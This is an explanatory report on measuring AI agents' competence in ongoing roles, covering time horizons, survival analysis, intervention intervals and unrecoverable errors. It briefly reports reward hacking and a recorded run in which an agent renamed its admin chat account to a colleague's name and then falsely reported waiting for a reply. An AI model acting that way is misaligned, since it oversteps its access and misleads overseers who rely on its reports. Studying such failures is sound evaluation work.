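# Measuring how long an AI agent stays competent in a role that never ends

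## Why an ongoing role needs a different measure from a finished task

The manager of a small shop orders stock, sets prices, pays suppliers, answers complaints and checks the till, then does most of it again the next day. The job is never finished. The owner can check the till on Friday evening, but it may be full even if the storeroom will be empty by Monday. The annual accounts cover more, but they close on an arbitrary date, and a manager can make them look better by selling down the stock in the last month. If the shop shuts, the job ends, but that does not mean the manager succeeded at it.

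A job of this sort is an ongoing role, with continuing duties and no final state that counts as completion. System administrators and account managers also hold such roles, and an AI agent can hold one. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result. The operator, the person or organisation that puts the agent in the role and bears the consequences, wants to know how long the agent will keep performing acceptably. A competence horizon is any measure of that length of time. The best-known measure of an AI agent's reach is instead the length of task it can finish.

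### The task time horizon

That measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second (picking which of four files probably contains a password) to 30 hours.

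1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and a piece of code marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a graded score, and there a threshold based on human performance decides what counts as a pass.
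3. A logistic regression then relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The fitted curve is p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where t is the length of the task, h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x).
4. The task time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is simply h.

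With natural logarithms, the same formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If its β were exactly 1, its odds of success would be 4 to 1 (80%) on a 27.5-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 440-minute task. Real curves are about that steep or somewhat shallower, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

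A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

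The time-horizon measure has problems even for finished tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. There were also too few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR began to mark measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and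 colleagues, 2026), still describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

More tasks, longer tasks and better curve fitting might cure all of this. They would not help with the shop.

### What a role does not supply

The method requires a task that ends, a human completion time for it and a single verdict of success or failure. Agent tests generally require an end. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the standard success rate as the average score across tasks, where each task scores one if the agent finishes with the "expected terminal state or answer" and zero otherwise. This measure doesn't fit an ongoing role such as running a shop, which has no terminal state.

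Human completion time can't measure the difficulty of an ongoing role, even if the role is given an end date. METR's scale works because some tasks take people longer than others, and the longer ones tend to be harder for AI systems. But if the task is "run this shop for a year", scored on 31 December, it takes a year whether the manager is gifted or hopeless, and whether the shop is a quiet kiosk or a failing department store.

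Cutting the role into small tasks also fails, because the tasks depend on one another. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. A shop's year can't be divided among 365 managers who each run one day in parallel, because even a ten-minute order with a supplier affects the shop's cash and stock the following week.

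An ongoing role produces results continuously, and a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end discards most of that information. Suppose two agents finish the year with the same profit, but one earned it evenly over the year and the other earned all of it by June and has sold nothing since. An operator deciding whether to keep them for another year should not treat them alike.

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and do not consist of well-specified tasks whose success an algorithm can score. Kwa and colleagues list further differences between their tasks and real work: no task involves another autonomous agent, the surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. A shop, by contrast, has competitors, seasons and suppliers who deliver late. The same paper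 found that models did worse on the "messier" tasks in its suite, although they improved on these at a similar pace to the others.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that tests requiring a mechanical judgement of success or failure create a selection effect by favouring clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up real jobs. He also argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, though that larger claim is open to dispute. The selection effect seems hard to deny, and it excludes every ongoing role.

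Another finding suggests that a replacement measure would have to account for context, the knowledge that comes from having done a job for a while. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The task time horizon therefore describes something like the ability of a capable newcomer. A shop manager in her third year has knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and an agent in a long-running role may build up such knowledge, or lose it.

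An agent can also be much better at some duties of a job than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how coding agents work inside the company, reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. A test suite averages these figures together, but in an ongoing role the duties that the agent fails at keep recurring, and someone still has to do them.

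Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human contractors whose times they used to measure task length. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their horizon came out at around 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on tasks that were going badly. But even if the corrected figure were eight hours, it would not measure how long any of the contractors could hold down a job.

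### Three clocks

"How long does it last?" also has more than one meaning, depending on the clock.

Calendar time is the time that passes in the world. Agent running time is the time the agent spends computing or using its tools. Human-equivalent time is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. METR's horizon is measured in human-equivalent time. People so often mistake it for the length of time an agent can act on its own that METR addresses this first in its FAQ. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

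"A month" is an ambiguous measure of how long an agent has worked. Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours, because people don't work around the clock, but a calendar month has about 730 hours. An agent could run for anywhere from a few minutes to all 730 of them.

Calendar time and running time differ most in jobs that are mostly waiting. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents on such jobs by replaying a sequence of events. An agent might have to watch a page of job advertisements, for example, and act at the right moment. An agent that keeps acting when it should wait wastes resources and may fail the task. Agents in these tests used from 70,000 to over 500,000 tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

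If two agents watch the same shop and both first need human help at the end of day ten, they have lasted equally long in calendar time. But if one wakes every hour to work for a minute and the other runs continuously, the first has lasted 4 hours in running time and the second 240. Both measures are valid, but a report that gives one without saying which it is would be close to useless. Calendar time matters most to an operator planning a rota, and running time to one paying for computation. For a comparison with wages, the operator needs human-equivalent time.

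### When the watching stops first

An operator cannot observe a role forever, and some agents will still be competent when observation ends. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a trial. They handle it with survival analysis, which also applies directly to agents.

Suppose an operator puts ten agents in charge of ten similar shops and watches each shop for the first failure that a human has to repair. After two weeks, two shops that have had no such failure close because their leases run out. After four weeks the operator stops watching.

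| Week | Running at start of week | Fail during week | Hazard rate | Survival at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 45% |

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In week 3, one of the four agents still running failed, so the hazard rate was 25%. The survival curve gives the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Each week's value is the previous value multiplied by the share of running agents that did not fail that week, so the figure for week 3 is 60% × 75% = 45%. The two agents whose leases ran out and the three still running at the end are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event, so the operator knows only a lower bound on how long each would have lasted.

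Leaving out the censored agents, which had not failed, is an easy mistake, and it makes the agents look almost three times as fragile as they were. The five observed failures came after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 weeks, an average of 1.8. But all ten agents together had five failures in 25 agent-weeks, or one per five agent-weeks.

In the largest part of METR's task set, 286 of roughly 460 human attempts succeeded, and only those count towards task length. If a person gave up after three hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, but the method discards this information. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in 2025, Rein, who co-wrote METR's paper, suggested using survival analysis to include the failures, and thought that doing it well would take more attempts per task. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, has since taken the failed attempts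 into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that this raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they double.

These methods assume that the reason observation ended is unrelated to the risk of the event. That holds when a lease expires, but not when a contractor quits because the task is going badly or an operator retires the agents that look likely to fail. Removing those agents before they fail makes the survival curve of the remaining agents overstate how long the whole group lasts.

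Hazard rates also explain why 50% is an odd reliability level to use for an ongoing role. If an agent performs a daily duty correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a constant hazard of 1% a day. The half-life model of agent failure also assumes a constant hazard. The agent's chance of a full year without a slip is 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.6%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Most slips in a shop are harmless, such as a wrong price that someone notices and corrects, so a competence horizon also has to specify which errors count.

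### A simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a simulated vending machine business on which such measures can be tried. The agent running the business starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders from them by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula generates each day's sales from price, weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer. The agent can see only its most recent 30,000 tokens of history, but it can keep notes in three kinds of database. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also choose to wait for the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier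 if the agent goes bankrupt by failing to pay the fee for ten consecutive days. Each model gets five runs. The main score is net worth at the end, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person also played the game for five hours for comparison. Simulated time and real time differ here too, since a run that covers months of simulated time takes 5 to 10 real hours. Because the cap counts messages and not days, runs stop at different dates (the longest reached day 222). An agent still trading at message 2,000 is therefore a censored case, meaning that we know only that it lasted at least that long.

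### Four definitions and five tests

Four quantities could take the place of the task time horizon in a role like this one.

- Time until a human has to intervene: the running time between one needed intervention and the next, where an intervention is any human action that changes what the agent does or repairs what it did.
- Time to the first unrecoverable error: the time before the agent makes a mistake after which a stated party cannot restore acceptable performance within a stated cost and time.
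- Net value produced per period: the value of the agent's work in, say, a week, minus all its costs, including computation, supervision and damage.
- Drift from a steady-state baseline: a lasting departure, larger than ordinary variation, from the level and spread of performance in a reference period after start-up.

Interventions and unrecoverable errors are events, so survival curves apply to them directly. Drift can be treated as an event once someone decides how large a departure counts. Net value is a rate, so it gives a horizon only if the operator sets a minimum and measures how long the agent stays above it.

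A good competence horizon should meet five criteria. One is that its definition works without an endpoint. The task time horizon fails this criterion and, strictly speaking, so does net worth at message 2,000, because the result depends on where the cap is set.

We should also be able to estimate the measure from a finite period of observation and state how uncertain the estimate is. This is hard when failures are rare. For example, 25 agent-weeks without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence and assuming a constant hazard, with a failure rate as high as about 11% a week.

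A measure of competence in an ongoing role should have values that can be compared across roles. METR's measure does this well for tasks because human working time gives a common unit for a bug fix and a machine-learning experiment. Ten days between interventions at a quiet kiosk, however, may not be the same achievement as ten days at a busy warehouse.

The fourth test is whether the measure predicts if an agent will be useful enough for the operator to keep. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) compares agents with aircraft, which people trust because they fly repeatedly and within tolerances, in all weathers. Steadiness matters for agents too, but it is not enough, because an agent that does nothing would also seem steady and rarely need correcting.

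Last, the measure should be hard to game, meaning that it should be hard to raise the score without raising the usefulness it is meant to measure. METR already has to guard against this in finished tasks, so its reviewers check flagged runs for reward hacks, in which an agent obtains the score without doing the intended work. In an ongoing role, the agent's developer also has a motive to game the measure because it wants a good number to publish, and an operator who has already paid for the agent may prefer not to examine its work too closely.

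## Time until a human has to intervene

The intervention interval is the time an agent runs between one needed intervention and the next. An owner who put an agent in charge of her shop so she wouldn't have to run it herself will probably ask about this interval first. But her logs record when somebody stepped in, which can be very different from when somebody needed to.

### Four intervals under one name

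Suppose the agent must get the owner's approval for any order above $500. At hour 6, the agent submits a $600 order and she approves it without reading it. At hour 20, the agent starts selling umbrellas below cost, a mistake anyone who saw it would correct. She notices at hour 45 and fixes the price. At hour 50, the agent asks whether she wants to stock a new brand.

| Interval | The clock stops when | In the example | What else affects it |
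|---|---|---|---|
| Approval interval | a rule requires a human's consent | 6 hours | the operator's policy |
| Needed interval | a human should step in | 20 hours | the standard of acceptable work |
| Observed interval | a human does step in | 45 hours | how closely people watch, and how far they trust the agent |
| Asking interval | the agent requests help | 50 hours | how the developer trained the agent to ask |

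Someone could honestly report that this agent ran for 6 hours before a human intervened, or for 50, depending on which interval they measured. Only the needed interval is a competence horizon. The other three are easier to record, so most published figures use one of them or a mixture. Self-driving disengagement reports, for instance, count both drivers taking over and cars handing back control.

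The approval interval is the easiest to change without modifying the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause before every consequential action, act and then submit the result for review, or run freely until it meets a risk signal such as an irreversible operation. The operator chooses among these and can choose differently for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting approval points by the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing them once an agent has proved reliable. If operators followed that advice, the approval interval would reflect changes in the agent's competence after a delay.

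The time until a human intervenes also depends on how much people trust the agent. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents told VentureBeat that their firm let agents make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Some of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents, and the agents are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month.

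The owner's approval at hour 6, which she gave without reading, took up her time but changed nothing the agent did, so it was not an intervention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than in the written policy. The evidence is how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

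### Why the first intervention says little

After an owner corrects a price, the agent keeps working and eventually needs correcting again. The survival curve for the first intervention uses only the part of each agent's record up to that intervention and leaves out the rest.

Suppose two agents each run for 100 hours. Agent A first needs help at hour 20 and then every two hours. Agent B first needs help at hour 2, perhaps because nobody gave it a password, and then every 20 hours. A runs ten times as long as B before its first intervention, but over the full 100 hours A needs 41 interventions and B needs five.

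The mean interval is total running time divided by the number of needed interventions, which gives 2.4 hours for A and 20 for B. Total running time includes the unfinished stretch at the end, so the calculation can handle a censored last interval. The estimate is still rough when interventions are few. If B's five interventions occurred independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is about 9 to 62 hours.

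The mean interval also ignores how long each intervention takes. If A's interventions are one-minute confirmations of a delivery address, they use 41 minutes of the owner's time, or 0.4 human minutes per agent-hour. If each of B's takes an hour of untangling the accounts, B uses 3 human minutes per agent-hour. A then takes less of the owner's time, even though it interrupts her far more often. She may still prefer B if she can't concentrate on other work when she is interrupted every two hours. So a report on an agent in an ongoing role needs both the mean interval and the human minutes per agent-hour.

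### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

Roboticists studied this problem when they wanted one person to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich used "neglect tolerance" to describe how a robot's effectiveness falls while its user attends to something else. Neglect time is how long the robot's effectiveness stays above the minimum the user finds acceptable.

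One example is a robot that accepts a compass direction and drives until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Its neglect time depends on how close together the trees and rocks are, as well as on the robot, just as the time until a human has to help a shop agent depends on the shop.

The second quantity is how long the human must spend with the robot each time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined this interaction time as the expected time needed to bring the robot back to peak performance. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, two formulas follow:

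- Attention demand, the share of a person's time that one robot takes, is IT / (IT + NT).
- Fan-out, the largest number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage, is the inverse of that: (IT + NT) / IT, or NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a shop agent runs acceptably for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. Its attention demand is 5/60, or about 8%. While it runs, its owner has time to help eleven other agents, so the fan-out is 55/5 + 1 = 12. Doubling the neglect time to 110 minutes raises the fan-out to 23. Halving the interaction time to 2.5 minutes also raises it to 23, so making problems twice as quick to fix increases the number of agents one person can supervise by as much as making them half as frequent.

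Crandall and colleagues added a test for mixed teams, which requires that each robot be able to wait while the human helps all the others. Suppose a kiosk agent can run for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of help, while a warehouse agent can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2. Together they need only about 37% of one person's time, so the team would pass a test based on averages alone. But while the person spends 15 minutes helping the kiosk agent, the warehouse agent drops below standard after 10.

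Fan-out is an upper limit, and later work mostly found it too high. People need time to work out what is happening when they switch between robots, and the robot's performance may keep falling during that time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, noted that the formula assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for its research staff in mid-August 2026 measures how many agents people ran, which may be more or fewer than they could supervise well.

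Olsen and Goodrich gave two ways to measure neglect time. In the first, an experimenter gives the robot a random goal and times how long it stays effective. The result depends on the robot and the difficulty of its surroundings, and it approximates how long the robot can run before a human needs to intervene. In the second, the experimenter watches real use and times the gap between one instruction and either the next instruction or a drop in effectiveness below the threshold. This comes close to the time people actually leave between interventions, and it catches problems the robot cannot detect, such as a promising path that leads to a dead end. It also depends on the user, because people who distrust a robot step in much sooner.

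Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also split neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a human estimates that it can. In their study, this model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it.

### What the field data measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how customers use Claude models as agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but could see only separate tool calls on the public API, which other firms use to build agents. They sampled 998,481 of those calls. The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify it.

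The main measure is turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

A turn can end because a human steps in, because the agent asks for help, or because the agent finishes the job, and turn duration counts all three even though finishing is not an intervention. An agent that correctly fixes a typo in 20 seconds has a short turn but needed no help. The 45-second median therefore probably reflects the size of people's requests more than how long Claude can go without help. A survival analysis would treat each turn that ends with the job finished as censored.

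Interruptions isolate the observed interval better. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Yet by another measure the experienced users trusted it more, since they let it act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the effect of trust on the observed interval depends on how people supervise the agent, and more trust can shorten the interval, the reverse of what happened with the robots.

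Human involvement was lower on harder tasks, although the need for it would presumably be higher. On the public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of ability than the turn lengths, because results improved as interventions declined. But the count is per session, and sessions have no fixed length. Staff also had four months to learn how to use the tool.

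The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If turn length measured only ability, it should have jumped at each release, because a new model suddenly changes what an agent can do. Trust grows gradually, as people see the agent handle one job and give it a longer one. Anthropic lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements among the likely causes.

This argument has some gaps. The chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which softens jumps, and users may not all change their habits on release day. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, also pointed to a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. The dip before it, which began in mid-January, is harder to explain if the chart measures only ability, since nothing suggests that the models had got worse. Anthropic suggests that the dip occurred because the user base doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby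 projects to more narrowly defined work.

The company concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which in this report's terms means that observed intervals are shorter than needed ones. That may well be true of coding, but a long turn shows only that nobody stopped the agent.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows that how much an agent does between prompts depends partly on the user. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice at the task and about twelve per prompt from an expert. The difference shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family. A shop owner who knows the trade might go longer without having to intervene, using the same agent, by giving it better instructions.

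In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks its research organisation gave to agents that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. In November, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* described a later assessment by the company, which tracked the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

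These shares give a rough estimate of the mean time until an agent fails or needs help, if we assume that the tasks are three and six hours long and that the hazard is constant. In human-equivalent time, that estimate rose from 2.0 to 3.9 hours on the shorter tasks and from 2.9 to 5.7 hours on the longer ones. The estimates differ between the two sets of tasks, so the hazard can't be quite constant, but both nearly doubled in seven months. OpenAI also found that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, so some tasks without an intervention may have needed one.

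### When is an intervention needed?

An obvious way to decide when a human should intervene is to have people read the record of an agent's run and mark the moments. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) reports a test of this on one run, in which a Claude agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomy. Three annotators worked independently from the same written instructions. For each action, they could mark that the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it was unsure of, but they were told to treat intervention as the exception.

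The three annotators flagged eight, six and fifteen actions. They never all flagged the same action, and only six actions were flagged by two of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.047, while the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. On Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people, the pair who agreed most scored 0.349. The pair who agreed least scored −0.181, which means they agreed less often than chance would produce.

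The same run needed help every 3.7 actions according to one annotator and every 9.3 according to another. The agent eventually fixed the bug without any intervention, so if "needed" means needed for eventual success, the correct number of interventions was zero.

The exact figures come from one run and three annotators, and could easily differ on another run or with other people. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, then redid the work after a clearer briefing. Modgil has since corrected errors in the paper's other half, on automatic triggers for intervention, but the corrections don't affect the agreement figures. Using a language model as the judge did not give a stable answer either. A small model flagged no actions, and Claude, run twice with the same settings, marked 6 actions for reflection the first time and 13 the second.

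Other work suggests that people agree better when the question is narrower. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators decided whether an agent should act, ask, request something or refuse, judging 156 separate scenarios. Their alpha was 0.437 on the four options and 0.543 on the choice between acting and not acting, which is still limited agreement but well above chance. Choosing when to intervene in a long run is harder, because if a problem builds up over ten actions, stepping in at any of the ten is defensible.

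Agreement is much higher when it is measured against a fixed rule. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a human annotator and an overseer program that followed set rules judged 60 episodes of agent work and agreed with a kappa of 0.900. In a second, blind study, kappa was 0.791 before the researchers corrected three keying errors and 0.921 afterward. A fixed rule makes the count repeatable, even if the rule is a bad one.

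*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) offers a better candidate for the rule, which is to step in if doing so would make eventual completion more likely than letting the agent carry on. An agent that has already noticed its mistake and begun a reasonable recovery doesn't need help, and neither does one whose method is merely untidy. In that work, a language model applied the test with hindsight, because it could see the rest of the run.

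An ongoing role is never completed, but the threshold from robotics can be used in place of completion. An intervention was needed if, without it, performance would have fallen below the operator's stated minimum within a stated period. A shop owner might require weekly profit above $200 and no complaint unanswered for more than two days, judged over the following two weeks. In a simulated shop, an experimenter can test this directly by rerunning the simulation from the same point without the intervention. In a real shop, somebody has to estimate what would have happened, and two people may give different estimates of the same thing.

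### An agent that asks a good question

At hour 50 the shop agent asked the owner whether she wanted to stock a new brand. Her answer changed what the agent did, so it was an intervention. It was also a needed one if the decision depended on what kind of shop she wants to own. But asking was a sign of competence, and a measure that counts the question against the agent would score an agent that guesses more highly.

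*Learning When and How to Intervene* uses a separate label, "hard pause", for cases where progress depends on information, authorisation or preferences that the agent does not have. In an ongoing role, the owner can likewise log these decisions separately from interventions that make up for the agent's failings, then report both the time between all interventions and the time between failures. If three of the owner's five interventions for agent B were decisions that only she could make, B needed her every 20 hours but failed only every 50. The minutes she spent on all five still count towards the total.

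Many of Claude's questions seem to be of this kind. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 7% came from people who had got enough help to go on alone. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that Claude may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

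Asking for a supplier's phone number is a poor question if the number is in the agent's own files. A question can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". If the agent signs a year's contract with the new brand and then asks the owner whether she approves, the log will show a question, but she was needed before the signature.

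### An agent nobody watches

Suppose the owner goes on holiday for two weeks and turns off her phone. The agent runs for 336 hours with no interventions logged, but from the third day it keeps ordering milk that nobody is buying. The observed time until intervention is at least 336 hours, even though intervention was needed after about 72.

Treating this record as censored at 336 hours would be wrong, because nobody was in a position to see a failure. The owner can partly correct the data by reviewing the records afterwards and dating each problem to when an informed person would have stepped in. If she had checked the stock every Monday, she would know only that the trouble began between two consecutive checks. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and survival methods can handle it.

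More often, supervisors watch only some of what an agent does, and their oversight tends to get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, through complacency, fatigue and too much reliance on the agent. If the measured time between interventions grows month by month, the agent may be improving, or the supervisor may be getting worse at noticing when to intervene.

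A long time between interventions can mean that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes or that reviewers miss them. Testing the reviewers is one way to tell which. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes giving them proposals that are materially wrong, with the action blocked before it can do harm, to see how many they catch. Suppose reviewers stepped in six times in 300 hours, always with good reason, and they catch 60% of planted errors. Then about ten interventions were needed, or one every 30 hours rather than the one every 50 hours recorded in the log. The correction assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones.

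The reported time until a human intervenes can be too long if the people reporting it don't see every intervention. Several companies that sell personal AI assistants, including Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, use human workers for tasks that the software cannot do reliably, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which relays a CNBC report. When Dazzle's system confused types of glass and began to consider whether a table top would fit a broken window, a worker noticed and took over. The customer may believe that only software is involved. If only the customer's interventions are counted, such an assistant could appear to run for months without help even if the company's staff step in every day.

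## Time to the first unrecoverable error

The time to the first unrecoverable error is how long an agent runs before it makes a mistake that can't be repaired. An agent running a shop might price umbrellas below cost, which the owner can fix that afternoon, or publish customers' card numbers, which nobody can make secret again. Both mistakes end the intervention interval because both need a human, but only publishing the card numbers counts as an unrecoverable error.

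Whether a shop can come back depends on who is trying and what they can spend, so the definition has to include both. Start with the operator's minimum standard of performance, a party R that will do the recovering, and a budget B of money and time. The state of the role at time t, or s(t), covers the shop's stock, cash, records and contracts, as well as the agent's own notes. A state is recoverable if R has some course of action that brings performance back to the minimum within B, with at least a stated probability such as 95%. All other states form the unrecoverable set, U(R, B). The agent makes an unrecoverable error when something it does, or fails to do, moves the role into that set. The measure is the time of the first such move:

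T = min { t : s(t) is in U(R, B) }

A flood can also put the shop in the unrecoverable set. The agent didn't cause the flood, so the owner should treat the record as censored on that day.

### Who does the recovering

Suppose the agent deletes the shop's price list on day 40. It can't restore the file itself because it has no access to the backups, but the owner can copy last Sunday's backup in ten minutes. If there were no backup, she could pay someone $400 to retype the prices from the shelf labels over a weekend. That counts as recovery if her budget is $500 but not if it is $200.

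A party that can do more, or spend more, has fewer unrecoverable states. The states that are unrecoverable for "anyone at any price" are therefore a subset of those for "the agent with its operator", which are a subset of those for "the agent alone". The time to the first unrecoverable error is shortest for the agent alone and longest for anyone at any price. The same log might give a horizon of 40 days for the agent alone and at least a year for the agent with its operator, so a figure means little without the party and the budget.

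If the agent must recover without help, the evaluator also has to decide whether "unrecoverable" means errors the agent could not fix or errors it would not fix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had the wrong name.

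The agent presumably could have changed the name back, but it never did. An operator who leaves an agent unattended gets its actual behaviour, so "the agent alone" should mean what this agent would do from that state. For people, who can get advice and take their time, it makes more sense to consider what they could do.

Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have fixed the account, because the name was stored on the chat server. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These figures are a language model's judgements, and because every run had already failed, they don't show how often agents fail. They do suggest that restoring an agent's state makes fewer errors recoverable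 than one might expect.

### Irreversible actions and decisive errors

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo. Most are harmless, such as sending an email that confirms the shop's opening hours. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible therefore doesn't measure how often agents make unrecoverable errors. An agent can also ruin a shop without taking any irreversible action, for example by leaving prices slightly too low until the shop can't pay its rent.

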